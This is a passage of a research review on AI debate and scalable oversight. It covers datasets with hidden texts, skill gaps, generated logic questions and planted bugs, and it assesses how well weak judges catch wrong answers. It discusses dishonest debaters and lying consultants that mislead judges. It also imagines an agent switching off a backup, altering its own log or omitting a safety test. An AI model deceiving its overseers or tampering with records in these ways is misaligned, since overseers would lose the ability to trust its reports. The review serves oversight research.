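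Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive without training them, by generating up to 32 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. When each debater argued against a copy of itself, the judge was more accurate with the debaters that won more often against other models. More persuasive consultants, by contrast, made the judge less accurate. Khan and colleagues also had 21 people judge debates and consultancies on 47 questions. They did better with debate, whether or not they could ask the debaters questions.

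Arnesen and colleagues showed that training could have a similar effect. They had a small open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, debate copies of itself. At each turn the model wrote two speeches, and the judge's confidence at the end of the debate determined which one the model learned to prefer. The reward did not depend on the answer key. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers had trained on human verdicts from earlier experiments, partly to stop it from deferring to consultants.

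The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points during this training, but it did not rise when Arnesen and colleagues trained consultants instead. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as at the start, while the consultants seemed to quote less and mostly repeated themselves. The reported p-value for the rise is below one in a million, which is probably too low. On 433 questions, 4 points is about 17 verdicts, and even if all 17 had changed in debate's favour, a test that counted each question once would not give a p-value that small.

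| Debaters | Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | People | Not measured as accuracy | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | People | Not measured as accuracy | 80% | 78% |
| Claude 2, trained (2023) | Claude 2, trained | 67% | Not reported | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 arguments (2024) | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 arguments (2024) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
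| Llama 3 8B, average over training (2024) | GPT-4-Turbo, trained | Not reported | 68% | 77% |

The rows differ in their questions, judges and rules, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

Later work moved towards questions that the judge can read in full, such as the programming problems and logic puzzles that Elasky and colleagues used in 2026. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues had already used hidden texts for only one of several kinds of task. Michael, Khan and Arnesen, each writing with colleagues, all list reliance on an information gap as a limitation of their experiments.

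### Do these datasets test more than finding evidence?

A critic could say that experiments with hidden texts measure how well debaters retrieve evidence. The judge reaches the correct answer by reading the right quotation and never has to detect bad reasoning, which debate is supposed to make possible.

Arnesen and colleagues provide the best evidence for this objection. They tested double consultancy, in which two consultants argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments, and the judge reads both. Judges were right 75% of the time, compared with 77% for debate and 68% for ordinary consultancy. Most of debate's advantage over ordinary consultancy therefore came from presenting both sides, and the chance to rebut an opponent added at most a little. Judges were also as accurate after one-turn debates, which allowed no replies, as after two-turn debates.

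Khan and colleagues found something similar when they varied what debaters could write. Judges were most accurate when debaters could only quote and least accurate when they could only argue. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy because it helped the debater defending the wrong answer. In a survey of the human judges, 81% of respondents said they relied mostly on quotations. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen its evidence poorly.

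Pang and colleagues argue that finding the relevant sentences is not enough to answer QuALITY questions. They searched each text for the sentences most similar to the correct answer and gave models up to 300 words of them. Even with a search that used the correct answer, the best model scored 78.3%, about 15 points below people who had read the whole text. But these models were from 2021, and a search for similar wording can miss the passage that matters. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a stronger judge could do with quotations chosen by a skilled debater.

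In the human debates, judges were less accurate with consultants than with debaters even though consultants revealed more of the story (5.8% against 3.5%), so the amount of evidence was not decisive. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a lying consultant. Finding that evidence requires someone with a reason to look for what the other side is hiding. In a debate, the opponent has that reason and can supply the passage that the liar left out.

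The objection is therefore largely right about debates between models. These experiments suggest that competition reveals relevant passages, but they do not show that a judge can recognise an invalid inference from facts it already has. Rebuttal may have mattered more in the human debates, where judges gave debaters 2.5 out of 5 for engaging with their opponents, compared with 1.6 for GPT-4. Michael and colleagues did not run a double consultancy, so their results cannot settle whether it did.

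### Overseeing an agent without watching every step

Finding hidden evidence may still be a large part of real oversight. Suppose an AI agent runs ten thousand commands overnight to reorganise a company's servers, then reports that everything went well. The engineer responsible could understand any one of those commands but has no time to read them all. A second AI system with access to the log could point to the line where the agent switched off a backup, and the engineer could check that line in a few seconds. The engineer's main difficulty is not having read most of the log, just as a QuALITY judge has not read the story.

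For this reason the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, asks for partially observable benchmarks, in which the overseer sees only part of what the AI system saw or did. On this view, information gaps are worth studying in their own right, not only as a stand-in for superior reasoning.

QuALITY represents this situation only roughly. Its texts are short enough for a judge to read. Pang and colleagues estimate that their untimed readers took 50 to 60 minutes to read a passage and answer 20 questions about it. The debaters also cannot change the text, whereas an agent might be able to alter its own log. Quotations from such a log would be weak evidence unless the overseer kept a copy that the agent could not change. The accusing system needs access to the full record, or it will miss the same things as the overseer.

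Absences are also difficult to show to a judge. An agent may have done harm by leaving something out, such as a safety test, and no single line of the log would show this. The honest player in the image experiment likewise could not show the judge an empty spot.

### What to check before using hidden material

The judge should not be able to guess the answer without the text, and the direct-answering condition tests whether it can. When Pang and colleagues gave models only the question and its four answers, the best scored 43.3% overall and 38.2% on the hard subset, both well above the 25% expected from chance. Radhakrishnan's judge scored 67% when choosing between two answers without the text, so debate added only about 6 points before the judge's training and 11 after it. Radhakrishnan's 2,086 questions match the number in QuALITY's entire development set, which includes easy questions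 and nonfiction. One of the published debates concerns a magazine article on how a president could conceal an affair, a subject where common sense helps a lot in guessing the answer.

Answers to questions about fiction from the hard subset are harder to guess without the text. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges began 91% of debates by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Without arguments, the model judge used by Khan and colleagues did no better than chance. Their human judges scored 60%, but on a separate batch of 24 questions, which is too few to show whether people could guess better than chance.

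Short quotations must also be able to settle the question. If one sentence is enough, the debate ends as soon as someone finds it, which is why Michael and colleagues removed such questions. But even an excellent debater may be unable to prove an answer that depends on the tone of the whole story. Khan and colleagues found that in 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the correct answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it required large inferences beyond the text. The readers' estimates of how much text a question needs are too inconsistent to sort questions reliably, because their median agreement is only 0.12. A more direct test would be for someone who knows the answer to pick quotations within the debate's length limit, and then to see whether a new reader can answer from those alone.

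The answer key should also be checked, for the same reason. After each debate, Michael and colleagues asked the debaters whether the official answer was correct. Based on the replies, the researchers estimated that even a perfect judge would agree with the key only about 92.5% of the time. Human judges in their debates came within 8.5 points of this limit, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be mistakes in the dataset.

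Finally, a model acting as judge must not have memorised the source. Project Gutenberg's books are free online, and Michael and colleagues think it likely that GPT-4 saw the stories in training. This does no harm when GPT-4 is a debater, since debaters are supposed to know the text, but a judge that remembers the story has no information gap to overcome. Khan and colleagues checked for this by testing the judge without arguments, and it scored at chance, which is reassuring. However, a model that recalls nothing from the question alone might still recognise the story once debaters quote it. Using texts that were never published, or were written after the judge's training data was collected, would remove this doubt.

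## Questions the judge can read but not reliably answer

A judge can read all the material and still reach the wrong verdict. Suppose a program passes every example in a problem statement but fails when the input is zero. A judge may read every line and accept the program because it never thinks to try zero. If a debater does think to try it, there is a skill gap between the debater and the judge. The term also covers differences in knowledge, such as when a debater knows more chemistry than the judge.

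Many researchers think skill gaps resemble the oversight problem more closely than hidden texts do. Kenton and colleagues say that restricting a judge to short verified quotations is artificial, and argue that such experiments cannot fully test debate's theoretical advantages. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, call hidden information a poor proxy for a difference in ability, partly because even a knowledgeable judge can fall for a lie too sophisticated for it to detect.

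With a skill gap, the judge also has to check the steps of an ordinary argument, because software can confirm that a quotation appears in a story but not that a reasoning step is correct. The judge can also attempt the question without a debate and will often score well above chance, so debate has less room to improve the judge's accuracy and more room to reduce it.

Skill gaps are also harder to control than information gaps. The size of a skill gap depends on the models and the questions, so the experimenter has to measure it.

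### Nine existing tests as two-choice questions

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared the two kinds of gap by adapting nine tasks from existing tests and drawing 128 questions from each. For most multiple-choice tests, they kept the correct answer and picked one of the wrong ones at random. This is easy to do, but the wrong answer picked is often not the most tempting one, so the judge may need less help.

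| Task | Questions | Hidden from the judge | The two answers | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Long stories | The story | Two of the original four | Comparison with earlier experiments |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions on Wikipedia articles | The article | Yes and no | Short texts that are quick to run, though models may already know the facts |
| GPQA-extractive | Very hard science questions | An expert's explanation of the correct answer | Correct and random wrong | The GPQA questions with an information gap |
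| GPQA | Very hard science questions | Nothing | Correct and random wrong | The same questions without one |
| MMLU | School and college exam questions | Nothing | Correct and random wrong | A wide range of subjects |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods | Nothing | One true, one false | A direct test of truthfulness |
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths | Nothing | Two generated programs, one with the wrong result | Maths and coding |
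| PrOntoQA | Logic exercises | Nothing | A correct chain of reasoning and an altered copy | Reasoning that needs no outside knowledge |
| MMMU | College questions with images | Nothing | Correct and random wrong | Images |

The two versions of GPQA come closest to a controlled comparison, because only the explanation differs. However, the hidden text in GPQA-extractive is an argument for the correct answer, so the debater defending a wrong answer has to find support in a document written to refute it, which is harder than quoting selectively from a story.

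Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now several generations old. Debates lasted three rounds, with a limit of 150 words per turn. The debater wrote four versions of each turn, and the same model chose the most persuasive. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could process images, so it also judged the MMMU debates, and there was no skill gap between judge and debaters.

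Debate beat assigned consultancy throughout, and its advantage over direct answering on hidden texts held for every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. On the five text tasks with nothing hidden, the comparison with direct answering depended on the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
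| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same model as the debaters | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, since Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no disadvantage to overcome. They conclude that debate had little or no benefit over direct answering on these tasks. The one positive result would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing four judges. But the study could also have missed a small benefit. The five tasks have a total of 640 questions per judge, and if debate changed whether the judge was right on 15% of them, the test would reliably detect only a difference in accuracy of about 4 percentage points or more.

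When the debater could choose its answer, the weaker judges were less accurate on these tasks with debate than with a lone consultant. Debater strength also mattered less here than on tasks with hidden texts. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges depend more on debaters for information the judges cannot get themselves.

Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, 12 from PrOntoQA and 12 from TruthfulQA. In 11 of the PrOntoQA debates, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's case. In 6 of the TruthfulQA debates, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing a reading that suited its answer. An experimenter can remove ambiguous questions before the debates, but a skill-gap dataset should include questions like those from PrOntoQA, where the judge often heard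 a sound objection and failed to use it.

Kenton and colleagues also suspect that the judges' training favoured direct answering, since developers usually test models by asking them questions directly. People may judge debates differently. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger flight. Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair against itself, with no hidden text. People chose a statement before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With a consultant instead of a debate, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

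These percentages are consistent with groups of about 92 and 80 people. In groups that small, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, and the final nine-point difference between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance. The change within the debate group, which began below 50%, is stronger evidence.

Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall was not quite significant (p = 0.068). Carro and colleagues chose a debater that ranks above the judges on general leaderboards, and they acknowledge that this is a limited measure of the gap between them. A general ranking is weak evidence of which model knows more about supersonic flight, and a judge that already scores 85% makes few errors for debate to correct.

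### Programs and grid puzzles

Elasky and colleagues measured the gap on the questions themselves, using 976 problems from CodeContests+ and the 120 evaluation problems of ARC-AGI-2. CodeContests+ is a collection of competitive-programming problems in which a program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. In an ARC puzzle, the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid, and every cell of the answer must be right.

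In the proposer-critic debates, the critic was a second copy of the proposer's model and could agree or disagree with the solution. Both wrote two rounds of speeches before the judge gave its verdict. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended its own chosen solution without a critic.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Solved by proposer alone | Solved by judge alone | Change in macro-F1, debate over consultancy (95% interval) |
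|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +0.140 (0.105 to 0.178) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.002 (−0.034 to 0.031) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +0.014 (−0.009 to 0.037) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +0.140 (0.061 to 0.227) |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +0.157 (0.062 to 0.258) |

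Debate helped in three pairings and made no detectable difference in two. In the three where it helped, acceptances of wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points as a share of all verdicts, while rejections of correct solutions hardly changed.

The difference in solo solve rates did not predict which code judge would benefit. The larger Qwen pairing had the smallest difference of the three, 8.5 points, and was the only one to gain.

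Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later speeches, the judges that had gained from debate gave the same verdict on 94% to 99% of questions. Kenton and colleagues similarly found that cutting debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect.

Elasky and colleagues also tested whether debate won only because it used more computation. On the code problems, they gave the judge two consultants, each defending its own solution without seeing the other's. With the larger Qwen pairing, two consultants did not do significantly better than one, and with the smaller pairing they did worse. This setup, called double consultancy, had nearly matched debate in Arnesen and colleagues' QuALITY experiments, but there the consultants argued for opposite answers. Consultants who each defend their own program may never mention a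 flaw in the other's.

### What the critic and the judge must each do

Elasky and colleagues explain the split with two conditions. The critic must tell correct solutions from wrong ones better than the judge does when it sees only the solution, and the judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to check.

One code problem asks for a tree in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected totals smaller than the number of nodes, but the smallest possible total for n nodes is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge retraced the examples from the problem statement and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tried three nodes and a total of three, a case neither debater had tested, and found that the program built a tree with a total of five.

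The gpt-oss judge wrongly dismissed a similar objection. The critic correctly warned that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge drew up a table of test cases, incorrectly claimed that the program had a special rule for zero, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

To see how common each behaviour was, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review a sample of transcripts. Among correct verdicts, the judges in the three successful pairings had done their own checks in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the format. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one. The small Qwen judge also checked less when a critic was present. No human verified these labels, so the large drops are more trustworthy than the exact rates.

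Not every judge benefits from doing its own checking. Kenton and colleagues found that asking a judge to reason step by step before its verdict tended to lower accuracy or make no difference. They suspect that weak judges who did this ignored the debaters' better reasoning. Even the Qwen3.5-35B judge sometimes invented bugs in correct programs that both debaters had approved.

Elasky and colleagues warn that their condition is only a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings. Both parts of the condition failed together in the two unsuccessful pairings, so it is unclear whether either failure alone would block the benefit. The ARC puzzles were also much harder than the code problems, so the critic's advantage is hard to separate from general ability. In every pairing, the critic and judge came from the same model family and may have shared blind spots.

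*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a companion post, adds three sets of hard maths problems and reports gains over consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and domain. One of the new gains is for gpt-oss, which had a macro-F1 of 0.746 after debate and 0.682 after consultancy. But that judge scored 0.750 when it only read the solution, so consultancy made it worse and debate roughly matched its score without either.

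### Screening a dataset before running debates

Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic's advantage on a small labelled sample before using debate to supply training rewards. An experimenter choosing a dataset can do the same:

1. Have the proposer and the judge each solve the problems alone. Drop the domain if the judge already solves nearly everything or the proposer does no better than the judge.
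2. Show the judge the proposer's solutions, without any arguments, and score its verdicts against the key.
3. Have the critic classify the same solutions and score it in the same way.
4. Subtract the judge's score from the critic's. Keep the domain only if this margin is clearly above zero, and then read some short debates to see whether the judge checks what the critic tells it.

In the worked example below, the critic scores are calculated from the published counts of correct and incorrect stances. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking after reading the critic's opening.

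| Pairing | Judge reading the solution, macro-F1 | Critic, macro-F1 | Margin | Judge checked | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, code | 0.661 | 0.856 | +0.195 | 97% | Keep |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, logic | 0.719 | 0.898 | +0.179 | 100% | Keep |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5, logic | 0.621 | 0.741 | +0.120 | 100% | Keep, after testing more puzzles |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 0.729 | 0.735 | +0.006 | 25% | Drop |
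| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, code | 0.789 | 0.731 | −0.058 | 16% | Drop |

These decisions match the debate results, but Elasky and colleagues derived the condition from the same five pairings, so the match does not test the procedure. A test would need new models and domains.

The sample also has to be large enough. With 120 puzzles, differences in macro-F1 in the logic experiments had margins of error of about 8 to 10 points, so the 12-point difference for Opus is only just distinguishable from zero. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points would take roughly 400 puzzles.

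A poor prompt can create a false margin by making the judge look weaker than it is. When Elasky and colleagues removed several instructions to be sceptical from the Qwen3.5-35B judge's prompt, its score when reading the solution rose from 0.661 to 0.746. The margin would fall from 0.195 to 0.110, and the measured benefit of debate over consultancy fell from 0.140 to 0.073. Elasky and colleagues treat the smaller benefit as the more reliable estimate. The same change made the gpt-oss judge worse, so an experimenter should try several prompts for each judge and use the best score as the baseline.

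A stronger judge has a similar effect. With Qwen3.5-122B as judge and the original prompt, the score from the solution alone was 0.801, which leaves a margin of 0.055. Debate's benefit over consultancy shrank to 0.033, even though the judge's score after debate barely changed. A dataset can pass the screen with one judge and fail with another, so experimenters should repeat the measurements whenever a model changes.

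Screening also limits what the final experiment can show. If researchers keep only domains where the critic has a large advantage, a positive result shows that debate can work under favourable conditions, but not how often those conditions occur. They should therefore report the domains they dropped. They should also run the main experiment on problems they did not use for screening, because a domain that looked good partly by luck will otherwise make debate look better than it is.

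### A critic that is free to agree

A commenter on the companion post, who had worked on earlier adversarial experiments, said this format does not sound like adversarial debate and called it a "scaffolded grader". On this view, the critic is just another grader that gives its opinion to the judge. Oversight researchers need to know what happens when a capable system argues for a falsehood, and a critic that may endorse the solution does not test that.

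Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debates were not adversarial. They said they let the critic choose its position, at Zachary Kenton's suggestion, because this gives the fairest comparison with a consultant who also argues for its own answer. They plan to train models on both this format and the zero-sum kind. In their proposed reward scheme, one debater gains and the other loses when they disagree. When they agree, both lose if they are wrong and otherwise earn nothing.

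This penalty should discourage careless agreement, but it could also give both debaters a reason to defend a bad solution. If the judge's verdict decides who was wrong, a critic that has endorsed the solution does better when the judge accepts it. In a zero-sum debate, the critic always gains by exposing the error.

The same commenter worried that macro-F1 favours debate because it penalises judges that mostly agree with the proposer. Elasky and colleagues recalculated the results with balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones, which is 50% for any judge that ignores the evidence. All five combinations that had shown a gain still showed a significant one, so the choice of score does not explain the gains. They were 13 to 14 points on logic and for the larger Qwen pairing on code, and about 6 points on maths.

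The charge of assisted grading is harder to dismiss. In the paper's three successful pairings, the judge's score after debate was within about three points of the critic's own, so an experimenter could have done nearly as well by copying the critic's stance without using a judge. The post concedes that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping", despite instructions to verify solutions themselves. That is hard to reconcile with the high checking rates in the paper, but a judge may check superficially and still adopt the critic's stance.

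Questions the critic gets wrong can distinguish these explanations. For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop must come from the difficulty of the questions, since critics tend to fail on harder problems. A good critic also gets few questions wrong. The Gemini critic was wrong on only about 11 of 120 puzzles, far too few to show whether its judge could resist a bad argument.

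Letting the critic agree freely also removes opposition on many of the questions where the judge needs it. In the published counts, the Opus critic endorsed about half of the wrong solutions, and the larger Qwen critic about a quarter. In each of these cases, two strong models supported a wrong answer. A critic assigned to oppose every solution would have looked for a flaw, but it would also have had to attack correct solutions. Running both kinds of critic on the same solutions would show how much of the benefit comes from honest grading and how much from opposition.

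Jiang and colleagues go further towards cooperation. They start from questions in three expert-level tests on which two models give different answers, at least one of them correct. The models then look for the exact point on which they disagree, and either may adopt the other's answer. The weaker judge reached 62.1% accuracy with this method, compared with 49.2% after standard debate, in which each model had to keep defending its first answer. But they assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they say that a fundamentally dishonest model would undermine either method. Their result is evidence about how two cooperative experts can best inform a weak judge, and leaves open whether the judge could catch an expert trying to deceive it.

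## Machine-generated questions and planted errors

Researchers call debate data "synthetic" when a program wrote the questions, when a program checked the answers, or when someone inserted errors into correct solutions. A dataset can have one of these features without the others. People wrote the maths problems in GSM8K, but Kenton and colleagues checked solutions to them by running code, and the wrong solutions were a model's own mistakes. They also used PrOntoQA, a set of logic exercises in which a program wrote the questions and the correct reasoning, and the wrong reasoning is an altered copy of the correct reasoning.

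### How a program writes a logic question

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, created PrOntoQA to test whether models reason or simply recall answers. Their program writes each question in four steps:

1. It builds a small hierarchy of three to ten kinds of thing. For example, every cat is a carnivore, and every carnivore is a mammal. Kinds can also have properties, such as not being herbivorous.
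2. It picks a kind and puts an individual in it, such as "Fae is a cat". It then moves up the hierarchy one inference at a time. Since every cat is a carnivore, Fae is a carnivore. It stops after a set number of inferences.
3. It turns the hierarchy into simple English sentences, which become the facts of the problem.
4. It asks "true or false?" about the final conclusion or, half the time, about its opposite.

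The program that generates the questions also prints the whole chain of reasoning, and the answer key is correct by construction. To make a debate question, Kenton and colleagues kept this chain as the correct answer and made the false answer by swapping "is" and "is not".

The experimenter can set the length of the chain, the order of the facts and the vocabulary. Saparov and He used chains of one, three and five inferences and measured how each setting affected InstructGPT, a 2022 model. When the facts were true statements about real animals, the model's accuracy was no lower with five inferences than with three, because it could skip steps using what it already knew. It could not do this with invented words such as "wumpus". On five-step questions whose facts appeared in the reverse of the order needed, its accuracy fell to chance.

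Even a generated question can give its answer away. In an early version of their dataset, Saparov and He found that InstructGPT chose "true" or "false" almost perfectly without following the chain of reasoning. If the question was whether Sally is a vertebrate, only one sentence mentioned vertebrates, so the model could answer by checking whether that sentence contained "not". They fixed this by adding a distractor sentence that gives the opposite property to an unrelated kind, such as "Every insect is not a vertebrate".

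The invented example below gets harder in two steps. In every version, the question is whether Nim is sweet and the correct answer is no.

| Version | Facts | Inferences needed | What a careless judge can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Nim is a tovel. Every tovel is a brint. Brints are not sweet. | 2 | Find the only sentence about sweetness and copy it |
| With a distractor | The same, plus: Larps are sweet. | 2 | Guess between two sentences about sweetness |
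| Longer and reversed | Larps are sweet. Pasks are not sweet. Every brint is a pask. Every gorm is a brint. Every tovel is a gorm. Nim is a tovel. | 4 | Lose track partway and accept a false link |

In the last version, the dishonest debater can argue that Nim is a tovel, therefore a gorm, therefore a brint, and that brints are larps, so Nim is sweet. Every step is sound except the claim that brints are larps. The honest debater only has to point out that this claim is not among the facts.

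A program can write as many of these questions as an experiment needs, with new words each time, so no judge can have memorised them. However, a large sample gives a precise estimate only for the kind of question the program writes. If a judge scores 80% on 10,000 such questions, the margin of error is below one percentage point, but the score doesn't measure how well the judge would do on contracts or medical advice.

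### What automatic checks confirm

A program can also check answers to questions that people wrote. Elasky and colleagues chose the programming problems in CodeContests+ and the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 partly because they found that most alternatives either were too easy for current models or had unreliable answer keys.

A test suite runs a submitted program on a list of inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones. CodeContests+ adds model-written tests to an older collection, so that the suites accept more of the correct programs and fewer of the wrong ones. But a suite checks only the inputs it contains. If a program fails on an empty list and no test includes one, the program is labeled correct in the answer key. If a critic then points out the bug and convinces the judge, the experimenters score the judge's correct verdict as wrong. They can catch some of these cases by running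 the critic's counterexample on both the submitted program and a trusted one and comparing the outputs.

ARC puzzles are scored by exact match, which makes the result objective but ignores the reasoning. A solver can reach the right grid with a wrong rule, and a critic who attacks that rule will then seem to have attacked a correct solution. If the example grids fit two rules, a sensible solution can also count as wrong because it uses the rule the designer did not have in mind.

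Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical theorems and proofs as code. A small core program checks that each step of a proof follows from the ones before it, but it cannot check that the formal theorem means the same thing as the original question. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a careless translation of a subtraction problem can be provable even though the original claim is false. To include a false statement in a debate dataset with the same certainty as a true one, experimenters need a proof of its negation, because failing to prove a statement does not show that it is false.

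The damage a faulty check does depends on how experimenters use it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the automatic checks that researchers use to reward models during training. It concludes that the harm depends less on how often a check is wrong than on whether the model can find the error and trigger it repeatedly. When experimenters only test a judge, each error in the answer key affects one question, so the error rate matters most. Training a judge on the key is riskier. For example, if the test suites never include an empty list, the judge may learn to dismiss every objection about empty lists.

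### Where the wrong answer comes from

In a debate with assigned positions, someone has to supply the false answer. Experimenters have mainly used three methods.

| Method | Example | What experimenters know about the error | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random distractor | Another option from a multiple-choice exam | That the option is wrong | It may be implausible |
| Altered correct solution | PrOntoQA chains with "is" and "is not" swapped | Exactly where it is | It may look artificial |
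| A model's own mistake | GSM8K programs that give the wrong result | That the final result is wrong | Someone must still find the flaw |

A random distractor takes almost no effort to produce, but it may happen to be true. *OA-RAG* (2026) shows how to avoid this when the facts are in a formal system. Its program hides one term in a true statement, draws distractors at random, and uses logic software to test every option and replace any that is mislabeled. Ordinary history and biology exams have no such software, so a person must check the options.

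An altered solution keeps the length and style of the correct one, and experimenters can score both whether a critic found the exact error and whether the judge reached the right verdict. Some alterations are easier to spot than others. If a program swaps every "is" and "is not" in the chain about Fae, the false version begins "Fae is not a cat", which contradicts the problem's text. The false link between brints and larps is harder to spot because everything before it is true.

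Kenton and colleagues took the wrong answers for GSM8K from a model's mistakes. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 32 short Python programs for each problem. The researchers ran them all and kept one that gave the correct result and one that did not. These errors are realistic, but the method excludes problems that the model always or never solves. Gemini 1.0 Pro was also one of the judges, and a judge may be unusually likely to accept the kind of mistake it makes itself.

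Critics can also do poorly on natural mistakes in hard problems. In an experiment for *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), researchers at OpenAI sampled solutions to difficult programming-contest problems until they had one that passed the tests and one that failed for each problem. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Showing them a model's critique of each program did not help significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the comparison was uneven, because they sampled many solutions to find each pair but only one critique per program. The pairs were still promising for oversight research, because people struggled to tell which program was correct and the tests provided the answer.

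### Do critics that find planted errors also find natural ones?

A planted error is useful only if finding it takes roughly the same skill as finding a real one. The first large study of this question focused on CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to critique code. The contest experiment was a side project of that study.

Most of the training data came from a process McAleese and colleagues call tampering, in which contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They were also asked to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors could then judge a critique by whether it mentioned the known bug. They agreed with each other on this far more often than on a critique's overall quality.

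OpenAI tested CriticGPT on bugs that contractors had inserted and on natural bugs that a human rater had already found in ChatGPT's answers. Contractors preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on natural bugs. CriticGPT's advantage over ordinary ChatGPT was also greater on inserted bugs when OpenAI didn't use its search procedure for producing longer critiques. CriticGPT had learned to leave out kinds of error that contractors seldom inserted.

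Some of the skill did carry over. CriticGPT found more natural bugs, with fewer false claims, than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of ordinary training. Critics that McAleese and colleagues trained without any planted bugs did much worse on both sets. The researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which contained no code. Where it reported a problem, a second rater who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. Second raters who saw no critique marked down 6% of flawless answers that much. Part of this difference may arise because the critique influenced the second rater, and because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had singled out.

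The comparison cannot isolate the effect of planting an error, because the two sets of bugs also differ in other ways. Someone had already caught every natural bug, so that set excludes the bugs people miss, which matter most for oversight. The inserted bugs were more severe, yet harder for people to find.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, came closer to isolating it. They trained three small models to multiply four-digit numbers and to solve 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the training solutions they inserted errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. They modelled these errors on the ones such models make on their own. For multiplication, they drew 10,000 planted errors at the point where a model had gone wrong, and in at least 95% of cases these included the exact error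 the model had made.

The models still learned to recognise mainly the planted errors. On multiplication, Gemma recognised 83% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones. On Sudoku, Qwen recognised 94% of planted errors but only 8% of natural ones. The best result was Qwen's on multiplication, where recognition was 100% for planted errors and 78% for natural ones, but the rate of successful correction fell from 99% to 40%.

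Wu and colleagues attribute this to the context in which errors appear, since planted errors are placed at random and natural ones occur where the model is prone to make them. The natural errors in their test came from a copy of the same base model trained on error-free solutions, so to notice one, a model had to reject a step it might well have written itself. The same difficulty arises in a proposer-critic debate when the critic is a copy of the proposer. But these models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and had to flag an error immediately after it appeared. A large model with time to review a finished solution may do better, but the experiment doesn't measure how much better.

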